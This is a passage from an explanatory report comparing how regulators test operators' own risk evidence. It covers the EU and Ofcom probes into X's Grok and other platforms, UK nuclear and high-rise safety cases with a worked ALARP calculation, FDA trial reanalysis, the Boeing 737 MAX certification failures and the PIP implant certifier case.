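The Commission may have to settle some of these points in its case about Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make people, including children, appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more.

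The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into X on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent a report before deploying the functions with a critical impact. The case was still open in early December.

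X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok. She concluded from the legal and technical links between the two services that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, it can find the reports incomplete without disputing any of X's ratings. The UK Supreme Court did something similar in *Finch*, where Surrey's assessment had left out the burning of the oil.

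Vergnolle also criticises X for rating child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one report. X called it a "highly adversarial area" but judged that its controls were managing the problem. The images Grok made don't prove that the rating was unreasonable when X wrote it, since X was rating its platform without considering Grok. But that makes the omission of Grok more serious, because X never revisited the rating for a product that could create such images on request.

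In other cases, the Commission has begun to fault what platforms wrote as well as what they left out. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its main feed can lead people into long runs of similar videos about sadness or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). On 3 December it made a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or how severe the harm from scam advertisements was on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said Meta had overlooked tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures, and noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Both companies can reply before the Commission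 makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover.

### Ofcom's "suitable and sufficient" test

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, another of the risks to children. Ofcom (2026) tells platforms to review these at least once a year and says they must update them before making any significant change. "Suitable and sufficient" is vague, so Ofcom's criticisms are the best guide to what it means in practice.

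Ofcom collected 104 assessments in 2025. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* gives the breakdown as 72 on illegal content and 32 on children, more than 10,000 pages in all. Many were comprehensive and well written. But in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) Ofcom reported "notable issues" and told platforms to:

- assess every kind of illegal and harmful content
- analyse their own features more closely
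- show that their controls work
- base decisions on relevant evidence
- make someone responsible for the assessment

Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that many platforms had not identified the risks of particular functions, such as encrypted messaging, and gave too little evidence for their ratings, especially low ones. In 69 of the 104 assessments, the platform had not named the person responsible. That omission is easy to correct and is weak evidence about the quality of the analysis. The unsupported low ratings matter more, because a platform that rates a risk low has less reason to reduce it.

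Ofcom mostly responded by asking for improvements. Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* reports that Ofcom had substantive concerns about 11 providers' approach and asked five to reconsider their risk levels, and that all of them sent revised versions or more information. Sim, a writer for the news site DIGIT, reports that in 2025 Ofcom raised concerns about Snapchat's assessments and that Snap added safety measures in response.

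The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, thinks Ofcom should have challenged more of the ratings. Its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) argued that Ofcom appeared to have "tacitly endorsed" most platforms' ratings, which the charity considered not based on the evidence. Ofcom doesn't legally approve a rating by not objecting to it, and it planned to collect new assessments between May and July 2026 and take enforcement action where platforms had not made the necessary improvements. But a platform that hears no objection will probably keep its rating, so the charity's concern is reasonable.

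Ofcom has been slower than the Commission was with TikTok Lite. It opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January 2026, partly to find out whether X's risk assessments were suitable and sufficient. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images. But in October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by 14 October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had also stopped examining whether X had properly assessed the risks to children, without reaching a conclusion, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

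Ofcom's clearest test of the duty to assess risks before launch concerns Instants, a feature Meta added to Instagram in May 2026 for sending photos that disappear after the recipient views them. The app sends each picture immediately, and many users sent pictures by accident. The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had made a suitable and sufficient risk assessment before the launch. Ofcom's George Lusty said that "significant changes to platforms must be risk assessed before they're launched". According to the Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*, Meta replied that Instants has safeguards, such as blocking screenshots, and that the company had briefed Ofcom beforehand.

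The Online Safety Act does not require platforms to tell Ofcom when they update a risk assessment before a significant change. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* reports that five of six platforms have promised to do so. Without such a promise, Ofcom may not discover that an assessment is missing until the feature is in use.

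## How do safety regulators decide whether a safety case is good enough?

A safety regulator asks whether the operator has shown that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator's inspectors are usually specialists, so they can disagree with the operator about the engineering, which a judge reviewing an environmental impact statement would rarely do.

### Why the operator has to make the case

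On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Inspectors at the time mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. In 1990, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator instead identify the major hazards of its own platform, explain how it controlled them, and submit this account, called a safety case, to the regulator. Regulations made safety cases compulsory in 1992.

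Nuclear operators have a similar duty under their site licences. Licence condition 23 requires an "adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety, according to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Other conditions require documents that justify the safety of construction, modification, commissioning and decommissioning. Most conditions set goals and leave the operator to decide how to meet them, as ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains.

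The burden lies on the operator partly because it knows the plant best and holds the data. Making the operator prove safety also means that a missing study counts against it. If the regulator had to prove danger, an operator could protect itself by not looking for problems. Cullen later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and wrote that a safety case should make people "think as actively as they can" about reducing risks. The burden is also on the company in criminal trials under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 when it is accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable. It must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

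### How much a company must spend

The phrase "reasonably practicable" got its usual meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much, but the Court of Appeal held that the Board only had to support those that needed support. Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

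Under guidance from UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, a company compares the net cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it would avoid. The net cost is the cost of the measure minus anything it would save, such as spending on replacement parts.

Suppose a fuel depot beside a housing estate has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 residents. An automatic shut-off system would halve that chance for the depot's remaining 20 years. The calculation below values each death prevented at £2 million, a round figure close to those British government departments use.

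- Deaths prevented: 100 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.1
- Value of preventing them: 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000
- Net cost: £1.1 million to install, less £100,000 saved on maintenance = £1 million
- Ratio of cost to benefit: £1 million ÷ £200,000 = 5

No statute defines what ratio is "gross". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, refers companies to figures that nuclear inspectors gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in the 1980s. The inspectors suggested a ratio of about 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and about 10 for high risks to the public. The residents' risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is high, because it is about the most that HSE tolerates for members of the public. At a ratio of 10, the depot could refuse the system only if the net cost were more than about £2 million, so it has to install the system at £1 million. If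 the initial chance of an explosion had been one in a million, the system would prevent 0.001 deaths, worth £2,000, and the depot could refuse it.

The values need updating as prices rise, and UKOPA revised the value in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) in January. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* treats the company's ability to pay as irrelevant. A company can still fail after showing that it has done everything practicable. For example, the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires the regulator to decide separately whether a launch's residual risk to the public is acceptable.

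Some lawyers think the word "gross" should be dropped from the test. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which advised the government to reset nuclear regulation, took up the criticism in November 2025. Without the word "gross", the depot could refuse any system that cost more than £200,000.

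There is good reason to keep some margin because the company usually supplies the estimates. If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000, the system is worth £2 million rather than £200,000, and a company that compared costs and benefits pound for pound would have wrongly turned it down. But a margin of ten can make a company spend money on one hazard when the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

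### What nuclear inspectors look for

Before nuclear inspectors consider this arithmetic, ONR tells them to check whether the operator has followed the relevant codes, standards and good practice. Where it hasn't, the operator has to explain why following them would be grossly disproportionate. It also has to record the options it considered and why it rejected the ones it didn't choose.

ONR expects a safety case to make claims and support them with arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence might be test results, calculations or operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and states any assumptions. Even a large file of test results therefore isn't yet a safety case if it states no claims, and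 ONR warns inspectors that it may be too early to assess such a file.

The case should also be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". An accurate case must describe the plant as it is, including later modifications. An objective case must state its weaknesses openly, for example in the summary, and avoid both optimism and undue pessimism. Undue pessimism can lead managers to spend their effort on the wrong hazard. Completeness requires a systematic search for hazards and faults in every mode of operation, including start-up and shutdown.

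ONR replaced this guide in June 2026. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted safety cases to become practical working documents again. The wording about accuracy and completeness comes from separate 2014 principles, which ONR is also revising. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

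The depth of a safety case depends on the hazard. The operator of a store for slightly radioactive waste can write a fairly short one. The operator of a reactor has to show several layers of protection, as independent of each other as practicable, and plan for what happens if they all fail. Even when the calculated probability of the worst releases is very low, the operator has to substantiate its claims about the equipment and people that would prevent them.

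Large projects usually need a new safety case, or a new version, at each stage:

| Stage | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| Early design | Why it chose this design over the alternatives, and how the design is likely to meet the safety criteria |
| Before construction | That the detailed design will meet the safety objectives, with enough analysis to support this |
| Before commissioning | That the plant as built meets the criteria, and that the planned tests will confirm what the case claims about its equipment |
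| Operation | That the operating procedures keep the plant within safe limits, and that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable |

ONR doesn't insist on these exact stages, but early submissions let it influence a design while the operator can still change it. An operator may carry an unresolved problem into the next stage, but it then risks a refusal after it has poured the concrete, when changes cost far more. The Greek migration ministry was in a similar position when it bought surveillance systems before fully assessing them.

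### Testing one claim about a reactor

One of ONR's sample claims is that a reactor whose graphite is in its "current condition" is "safe" to restart, and then to run at normal power for a stated number of years. The cores of many British reactors are stacks of graphite bricks, with channels through them for fuel and control rods. Radiation gradually cracks the bricks, and a badly distorted channel could stop a control rod from dropping in to shut the reactor down.

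Suppose an operator wants to run such a reactor for two years. An inspector would begin with the wording, because "safe" and "current condition" are vague. The operator might replace them with three narrower claims: that no more than 10% of the bricks are cracked now, that no more than 20% will be cracked in two years, and that every control rod would still drop in if 20% were cracked, even in an earthquake. The inspector would then ask whether these three claims are enough to establish the original one. They are not enough if cracked bricks could also block the gas that cools the fuel, because none of them covers that possibility.

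The inspector then examines the evidence. If the operator filmed one channel in ten to count the cracks, the inspector asks whether those channels were typical or just the easiest to reach. If a laboratory rig showed that rods drop freely between cracked bricks, the inspector asks how closely the rig matches this reactor. Important claims usually need several kinds of evidence, because evidence of a single kind may share a hidden flaw. The inspector also looks for evidence against the operator's claims. If bricks at a sister plant cracked faster than its operator had predicted, the safety case should explain why that won't happen here.

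Suppose the operator forecasts that the reactor core will be safe for two years, but the inspection data support only eight months. Even if the rest of the safety case holds up, the operator has failed to support its claim, and the inspector doesn't have to show that the reactor would be unsafe in the ninth month. The operator can either do more work or ask for approval for eight months and then inspect the core again. In *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential towards a forecast about buried nuclear waste.

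ONR asks operators not to use government policy or similar considerations, such as the country's need for electricity, to argue that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. But ONR can weigh these considerations itself, even if the operator hasn't met that standard. It may therefore let a plant run without finding that its safety case succeeded.

### England's high-rise buildings

Owners of English tower blocks have had only a few years to learn what inspectors expect, while nuclear operators have had decades. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created the Building Safety Regulator. The owner or manager of an occupied high-rise must now assess the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire, take all reasonable steps to manage them, and write a safety case report. When the regulator calls a building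 in for assessment, it issues or refuses a building assessment certificate.

The Building Safety Regulator refused 125 of the first 170 applications it assessed, up to July 2025 (Inside Housing, *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*). The regulator gave a parliamentary committee figures for August, and a minister's written answer to Parliament gave the totals for December (Dixon, 2025, *Buildings*). Brocade (2026), a vendor that writes for building managers, published figures from a freedom of information reply the following May. The last column below is calculated from the changes between these totals.

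| Date | Decided so far | Refused so far | Refusal rate so far | Refusal rate since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 170 | 125 | 74% | – |
| 29 August 2025 | 346 | 268 | 77% | 81% |
| Early December 2025 | 614 | 448 | 73% | 67% |
| 19 May 2026 | 1,012 | 658 | 65% | 53% |

Refusals have become less common, but the reason isn't clear. Owners may have learned from earlier decisions. The regulator also began with the tallest buildings and those with known dangers, such as flammable cladding, so later applicants may have had buildings that were easier to defend. By December, 1,224 applications were still undecided.

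The regulator told the committee that some owners had not properly assessed the risks and others had not shown that they were taking all reasonable steps to manage them. A few had not considered structural failure. Andrew Saunders, an adviser at the regulator, told Inside Housing that some owners assumed their existing fire risk assessment was all they needed. The safety cases ranged from two and a half pages to 732, and he thought 30 to 40 pages was about right.

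An owner can fail for lacking a full strategy for involving residents, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the building is dangerous. A refusal also doesn't close the building, because people already live there. The regulator can demand improvements, but unlike ONR, which can act before a reactor starts, it can't prevent the risk from arising.

### Gateway 2, the check before building

Since October 2023, builders have needed the regulator's approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before they start building a new tower or doing major work on an existing one. Under the old system, work could begin while building inspectors were still considering the plans.

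At first the Building Safety Regulator turned down most of the applications it decided, and took much longer than the legal deadline of 12 weeks. In the 12 weeks to August 2025 it approved 39% of applications for new buildings, with a median wait of 43 weeks, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 it approved 40 of 42 applications (95%) for new buildings and conversions, after a median of 20 weeks. For repairs such as replacing dangerous cladding, it approved 93% after a median of 32 weeks, compared with 32% and 44 weeks a year earlier.

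These approval rates leave out applications that the regulator rejected as invalid or that the applicant withdrew. Between April and June 2026, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) approved 73% of the 237 applications it decided for work inside existing high-rises, but another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. Counting those as failures lowers the approval rate to about a third. For new buildings, the same adjustment lowers the rate from 89% to 61%. So a rising approval rate may partly mean that the regulator now screens out poor applications sooner.

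The regulator accepts much of the blame for the delays. It had to assemble a team for each application from building inspectors, fire officers and engineers who mostly worked for other organisations, and convening each team took five to six weeks on average. It has since hired more of its own specialists. Delay also harms safety when the application is for repairs. According to Westminster Brief's *Building Safety Regulator*, an MP told the Commons that residents of Sundowner Court in Southampton had been out of their homes for almost a year because of fire defects, while the regulator was taking up to 40 weeks to approve some repair plans. The minister agreed that such waits were unacceptable.

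### Weak safety cases or unclear standards?

Some of the safety cases were plainly weak because they didn't mention structural failure. An owner doesn't need detailed guidance to know that an assessment of fire and structural failure should cover both. At Gateway 2, the regulator rejected 40% of applications before assessing them, often because they lacked basic information that the law required. The technical standards for the buildings had hardly changed, and builders mainly had to show more thoroughly that they met them.

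The regulator has also caught real dangers. A fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade inspected one newly finished block and found multiple failures in its fire safety systems. The regulator refused to let residents move in until the developer had corrected them.

But the standards were unclear too. The detailed regulations arrived about a year late, so the early guidance covered general principles, and the regulator has said its guidance on applying for building approval came out much later than it wanted. Builders complained that different teams made inconsistent decisions. In 2026, a construction lawyer wrote in an article published by Chambers that many owners were still unsure how much technical detail and evidence a safety case needed. That June, the regulator published new guidance on common shortfalls in Gateway 2 applications for external repairs and on how much detail it expected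 in them.

The speed of the improvement at Gateway 2 suggests that unclear standards and poor communication were a large part of the problem. Approvals rose from 39% to 95% in 15 months, and architects probably did not become that much better at designing safe towers in that time. They more likely learned what to submit, helped by a regulator that talked to them more and increasingly approved plans on condition that builders settled the remaining details later. The regulator may also have become more lenient under pressure to get homes built, and the approval rates can't rule that out.

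For occupied buildings, weak safety cases probably explain more of the refusals, though the owners' resources also seem to matter. In Brocade's figures, registered social landlords passed about half the time, while resident-run companies passed less than a fifth of the time. Councils are experienced but passed only 20% of the time, so the age and condition of the buildings may matter as well.

The regulator could learn more from its own decisions. It gives each owner the reasons for a refusal, but it told the freedom of information applicant that it does not track those reasons. Tracking them would show whether hundreds of owners had made the same mistake, which would suggest that the regulator's guidance was at fault. The regulator could also have two teams assess the same safety cases separately and see how often they disagreed.

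## How do product regulators check a manufacturer's own evidence?

Manufacturers run most of the tests on their own products, so a regulator must decide how much of that work to check and who should check it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) re-examines drug trials itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. For breast implants, the EU relies on private certifiers that the manufacturers choose and pay. The FDA's approach takes the most work, but delegation and private certification have both failed badly.

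### Reanalysing a drug trial

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that it works. Federal law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude the drug has the effect the company claims. A well-controlled study compares patients given the drug with similar patients given something else, often a placebo. The company must also show that the drug is safe, which in practice means its benefits outweigh its side effects.

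Drug companies give the FDA data on individual patients as well as averages, so the agency's reviewers can repeat a company's calculations and then try different ones. Suppose 1,000 people take a new painkiller and 1,000 take a placebo, and the company reports that the drug helped 50% of patients and the placebo 40%. But 200 people stopped taking the drug because it made them sick, and the company left them out, so its 50% is 400 out of 800. A reviewer who counts those 200 as failures gets 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, which is no better than the placebo.

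FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the company's data with the original medical records, because reanalysis can't show whether the data are genuine. If the data include a blood test from a day the patient never came in, the inspectors know something is wrong. They can't visit every site in a large trial, so they concentrate on those that matter most to the result or look unusual.

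Neither check helps much with rare harms. If a drug destroys the liver of 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases.

A useless drug can also succeed in a trial by luck. A trial usually counts as successful if a useless drug would do that well by chance no more than 2.5% of the time, or 1 in 40. A useless drug would succeed in two independent trials at most 1 time in 1,600. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer group, the FDA generally read a 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials, until Congress in 1997 let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 had only one main trial.

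In February 2026, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (2026) made one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as evidence from animal studies or similar drugs, the normal requirement in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the policy changed without a change to the statute. Legal experts told STAT it was unclear whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). The FDA has since issued draft guidance that appears to widen the use of single trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

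Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial is only one of several ways to establish that a drug works. Their argument is convincing for the sixth drug of a familiar type, where the first five show what to expect, but less so for a new kind of drug that has worked only in mice. The FDA's reanalysis can't make up for the missing trial, because a chance result looks the same in the data as a real effect.

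### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check whether a design meets the agency's rules. These employees stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to put the public's interests first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate work this way, and that doing so isn't unsafe in itself if the regulator supervises it properly.

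The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Four months earlier, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor MCAS was using gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

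### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't. They rated such failures on a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, with worse ratings requiring stronger protection. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing chose "major" for normal flight, meaning the failure might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. That rating did not require a backup such as a second sensor.

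For less usual flight conditions, Boeing treated the MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so MCAS itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the limit (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not standard practice, because the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance that the team thought was meant for choosing flight tests.

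At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing repeated its simulator evaluation and kept the "major" rating. But it did not consistently update the safety documents, and some of those prepared for the FAA never described the low-speed function.

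Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made Boeing's assumptions about pilots much more important. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in that time. Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped after little more than two seconds, however slow the pilot was, but under the new one it could continue for about nine. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would therefore face more than twice the movement Boeing expected. If the pilot corrected it with the trim switches but the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

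The four-second figure was weak evidence of how quickly airline pilots respond. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the problem. Boeing's simulator tests were also too easy. The NTSB found that Boeing had moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor that might cause the movement. On the flights that crashed, the same sensor fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once.

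The assessment was therefore easier to defend for the original design than for the one Boeing sold, but it had a weakness even at the start. In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in internal documents for years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA about it, because no rule specifically required the company to do so.

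### Why the FAA did not catch it

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer with delegated authority to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor. The main argument for delegation is that a company's own engineers already know enough to ask such questions, while an outside inspector might need months to learn. But the engineer could raise the question inside Boeing without anyone at the FAA hearing about it.

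Another delegated employee approved a plan that made the FAA's job harder. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the tail. This was technically true, but the FAA gave MCAS less attention as a result.

The FAA at first kept the right to approve the main safety assessments that covered MCAS, but handed it to Boeing in the last few months before certification. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched it work in flight tests. The flight-test staff did know about the low-speed extension, but the certification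 engineers, who needed to judge its effect, told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they didn't, as Courthouse News reports.

Official reviewers agreed that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Its members also thought the FAA might have had too few specialists, and they heard of signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff. The House committee's Democratic staff called the oversight "grossly insufficient". In 2021 the inspector general found that the delegated staff were not independent enough and gave the FAA 14 recommendations, which it accepted, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

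The FAA's draft review, written between the two 737 MAX crashes, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. If the review was correct, the plane's assessment was legally adequate even though it was disastrously wrong.

Taking work back from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee independence either. While recertifying the 737 MAX after the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the tests.

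### The certifier and the industrial silicone

Under the EU's old directive on medical devices, a breast implant needed approval from a "notified body", a private firm that a government has authorised to check manufacturers. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP had hidden this from TÜV, which announced its visits in advance.

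Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that TÜV could have uncovered the fraud by examining PIP's business records, testing its products and visiting unannounced.

Purchase records might expose such a fraud. A factory that makes 10,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 3 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only half a tonne of approved gel, an auditor should ask where the rest came from. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't require a laboratory.

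The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to do any of the three things Schmitt listed. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether it does. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, explain that the court also confirmed that certifiers exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them. Before the ruling, a French court had held TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts had not.

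The ruling has a sensible basis. The manufacturer is primarily responsible for its product, and the directive allowed certifiers to make surprise visits but did not require them to. If certifiers had to assume fraud everywhere, honest firms would pay for a lot of unnecessary testing.

A certifier that has to investigate only when it has evidence of a problem is unlikely to find that evidence if it doesn't investigate. It also has a commercial reason not to, because a manufacturer that dislikes surprise visits can hire another certifier next time. In *Bridges*, by contrast, English judges held that the police had to investigate whether their software was biased even though nobody had evidence that it was. The EU partly fixed the problem with certifiers in April 2017, through a new regulation that required them to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

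### When EU judges review the science

EU institutions themselves decide whether to allow some products, such as pesticides and feed additives, and companies or member states can challenge those decisions in court. Two rulings by the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, show what the judges look for.

*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. The EU's Council, which represents national governments, banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer argued that the Council had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

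The judges required a scientific risk assessment before any such ban. *Precautionary Principle*, a case note on the ruling, explains that experts had to carry out the assessment and that their advice had to rest on "excellence, independence and transparency". But the Council did not have to wait for proof that the antibiotic would harm people if the risk was more than hypothetical. It could also disagree with its scientific advisers, who had seen no immediate danger, if it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

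The same court annulled the approval of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. The European Commission had added it to the EU's list of permitted pesticides in 2003, and Sweden challenged the decision with support from Denmark, Austria and Finland. The Court of First Instance (2007) found fault with both the Commission's procedure and its conclusion. The Commission had not dealt with studies on a possible link to Parkinson's disease, and it had approved paraquat despite a field study in Guatemala in which a worker's exposure exceeded the safe limit.

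The Commission had relied partly on safeguards to protect hares and ground-nesting birds. IEEP (2007), an environmental policy institute, reports that the judges saw too little evidence that some of these safeguards worked. Syngenta, which sold paraquat, was "surprised" by the ruling and said it had comprehensive data on the product's safety, according to AgriBusiness Global's *EU*.

Uncertainty counted against the product both times, much as it counts against a project in the EU's protected-site cases. Pfizer lost because the Council could act on a serious but unproven risk. The Commission lost because it had approved paraquat without removing reasonable doubts about its safety. In both cases, the judges checked whether the institution had considered the relevant studies and whether its conclusion followed from them. They did not run experiments or choose between rival scientists.

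### What each arrangement can detect

| Who checks | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own reviewers | Mistakes and selective reporting, and invented data at the sites they inspect | Rare harms, lucky results, and fraud at other sites | Many specialist staff, and a longer wait for useful products |
| The manufacturer's staff, for the regulator | Design faults that only people close to the work would notice | Problems that staff raise only inside the company | Low at first, but the regulator still needs experts to supervise |
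| A private certifier | Poor quality control and obvious warning signs | Deliberate concealment, if it announces its visits and tests nothing | A fee, which the manufacturer pays |
| A court | Studies the regulator ignored, and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence | Anything missing from the papers before it | Years of litigation, often with the product still on sale |

The FDA requires data on individual patients, and a similar rule would have been useful at the FAA. If Boeing had had to submit every simulator result, FAA engineers would have had the test in which the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. They could have found it, though they might have overlooked it among thousands of others.

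More data from PIP would have helped little, because a company that lies to its auditor can also falsify its test results. Catching PIP required evidence it didn't control, such as a supplier's invoices or a laboratory test of an implant from a surgeon's stock. PIP's own staff already knew about the silicone, so a delegated employee would not have needed to discover anything but would have had to report the employer.

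A regulator can't repeat all of a manufacturer's work. One compromise is to delegate most approvals and fully re-examine a random tenth of them. The people making these approvals would then take more care, since they couldn't predict which ones the regulator would check. But the regulator would still have a 90% chance of missing a single fatal flaw, so it also has to examine every approval for the most dangerous parts of the design. To do that, it must identify those parts without relying on the manufacturer's description. The FAA paid little attention to MCAS largely because Boeing had presented it as a modest change to a system the FAA already knew.

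## What signs tell reviewers that an assessment is box-ticking?

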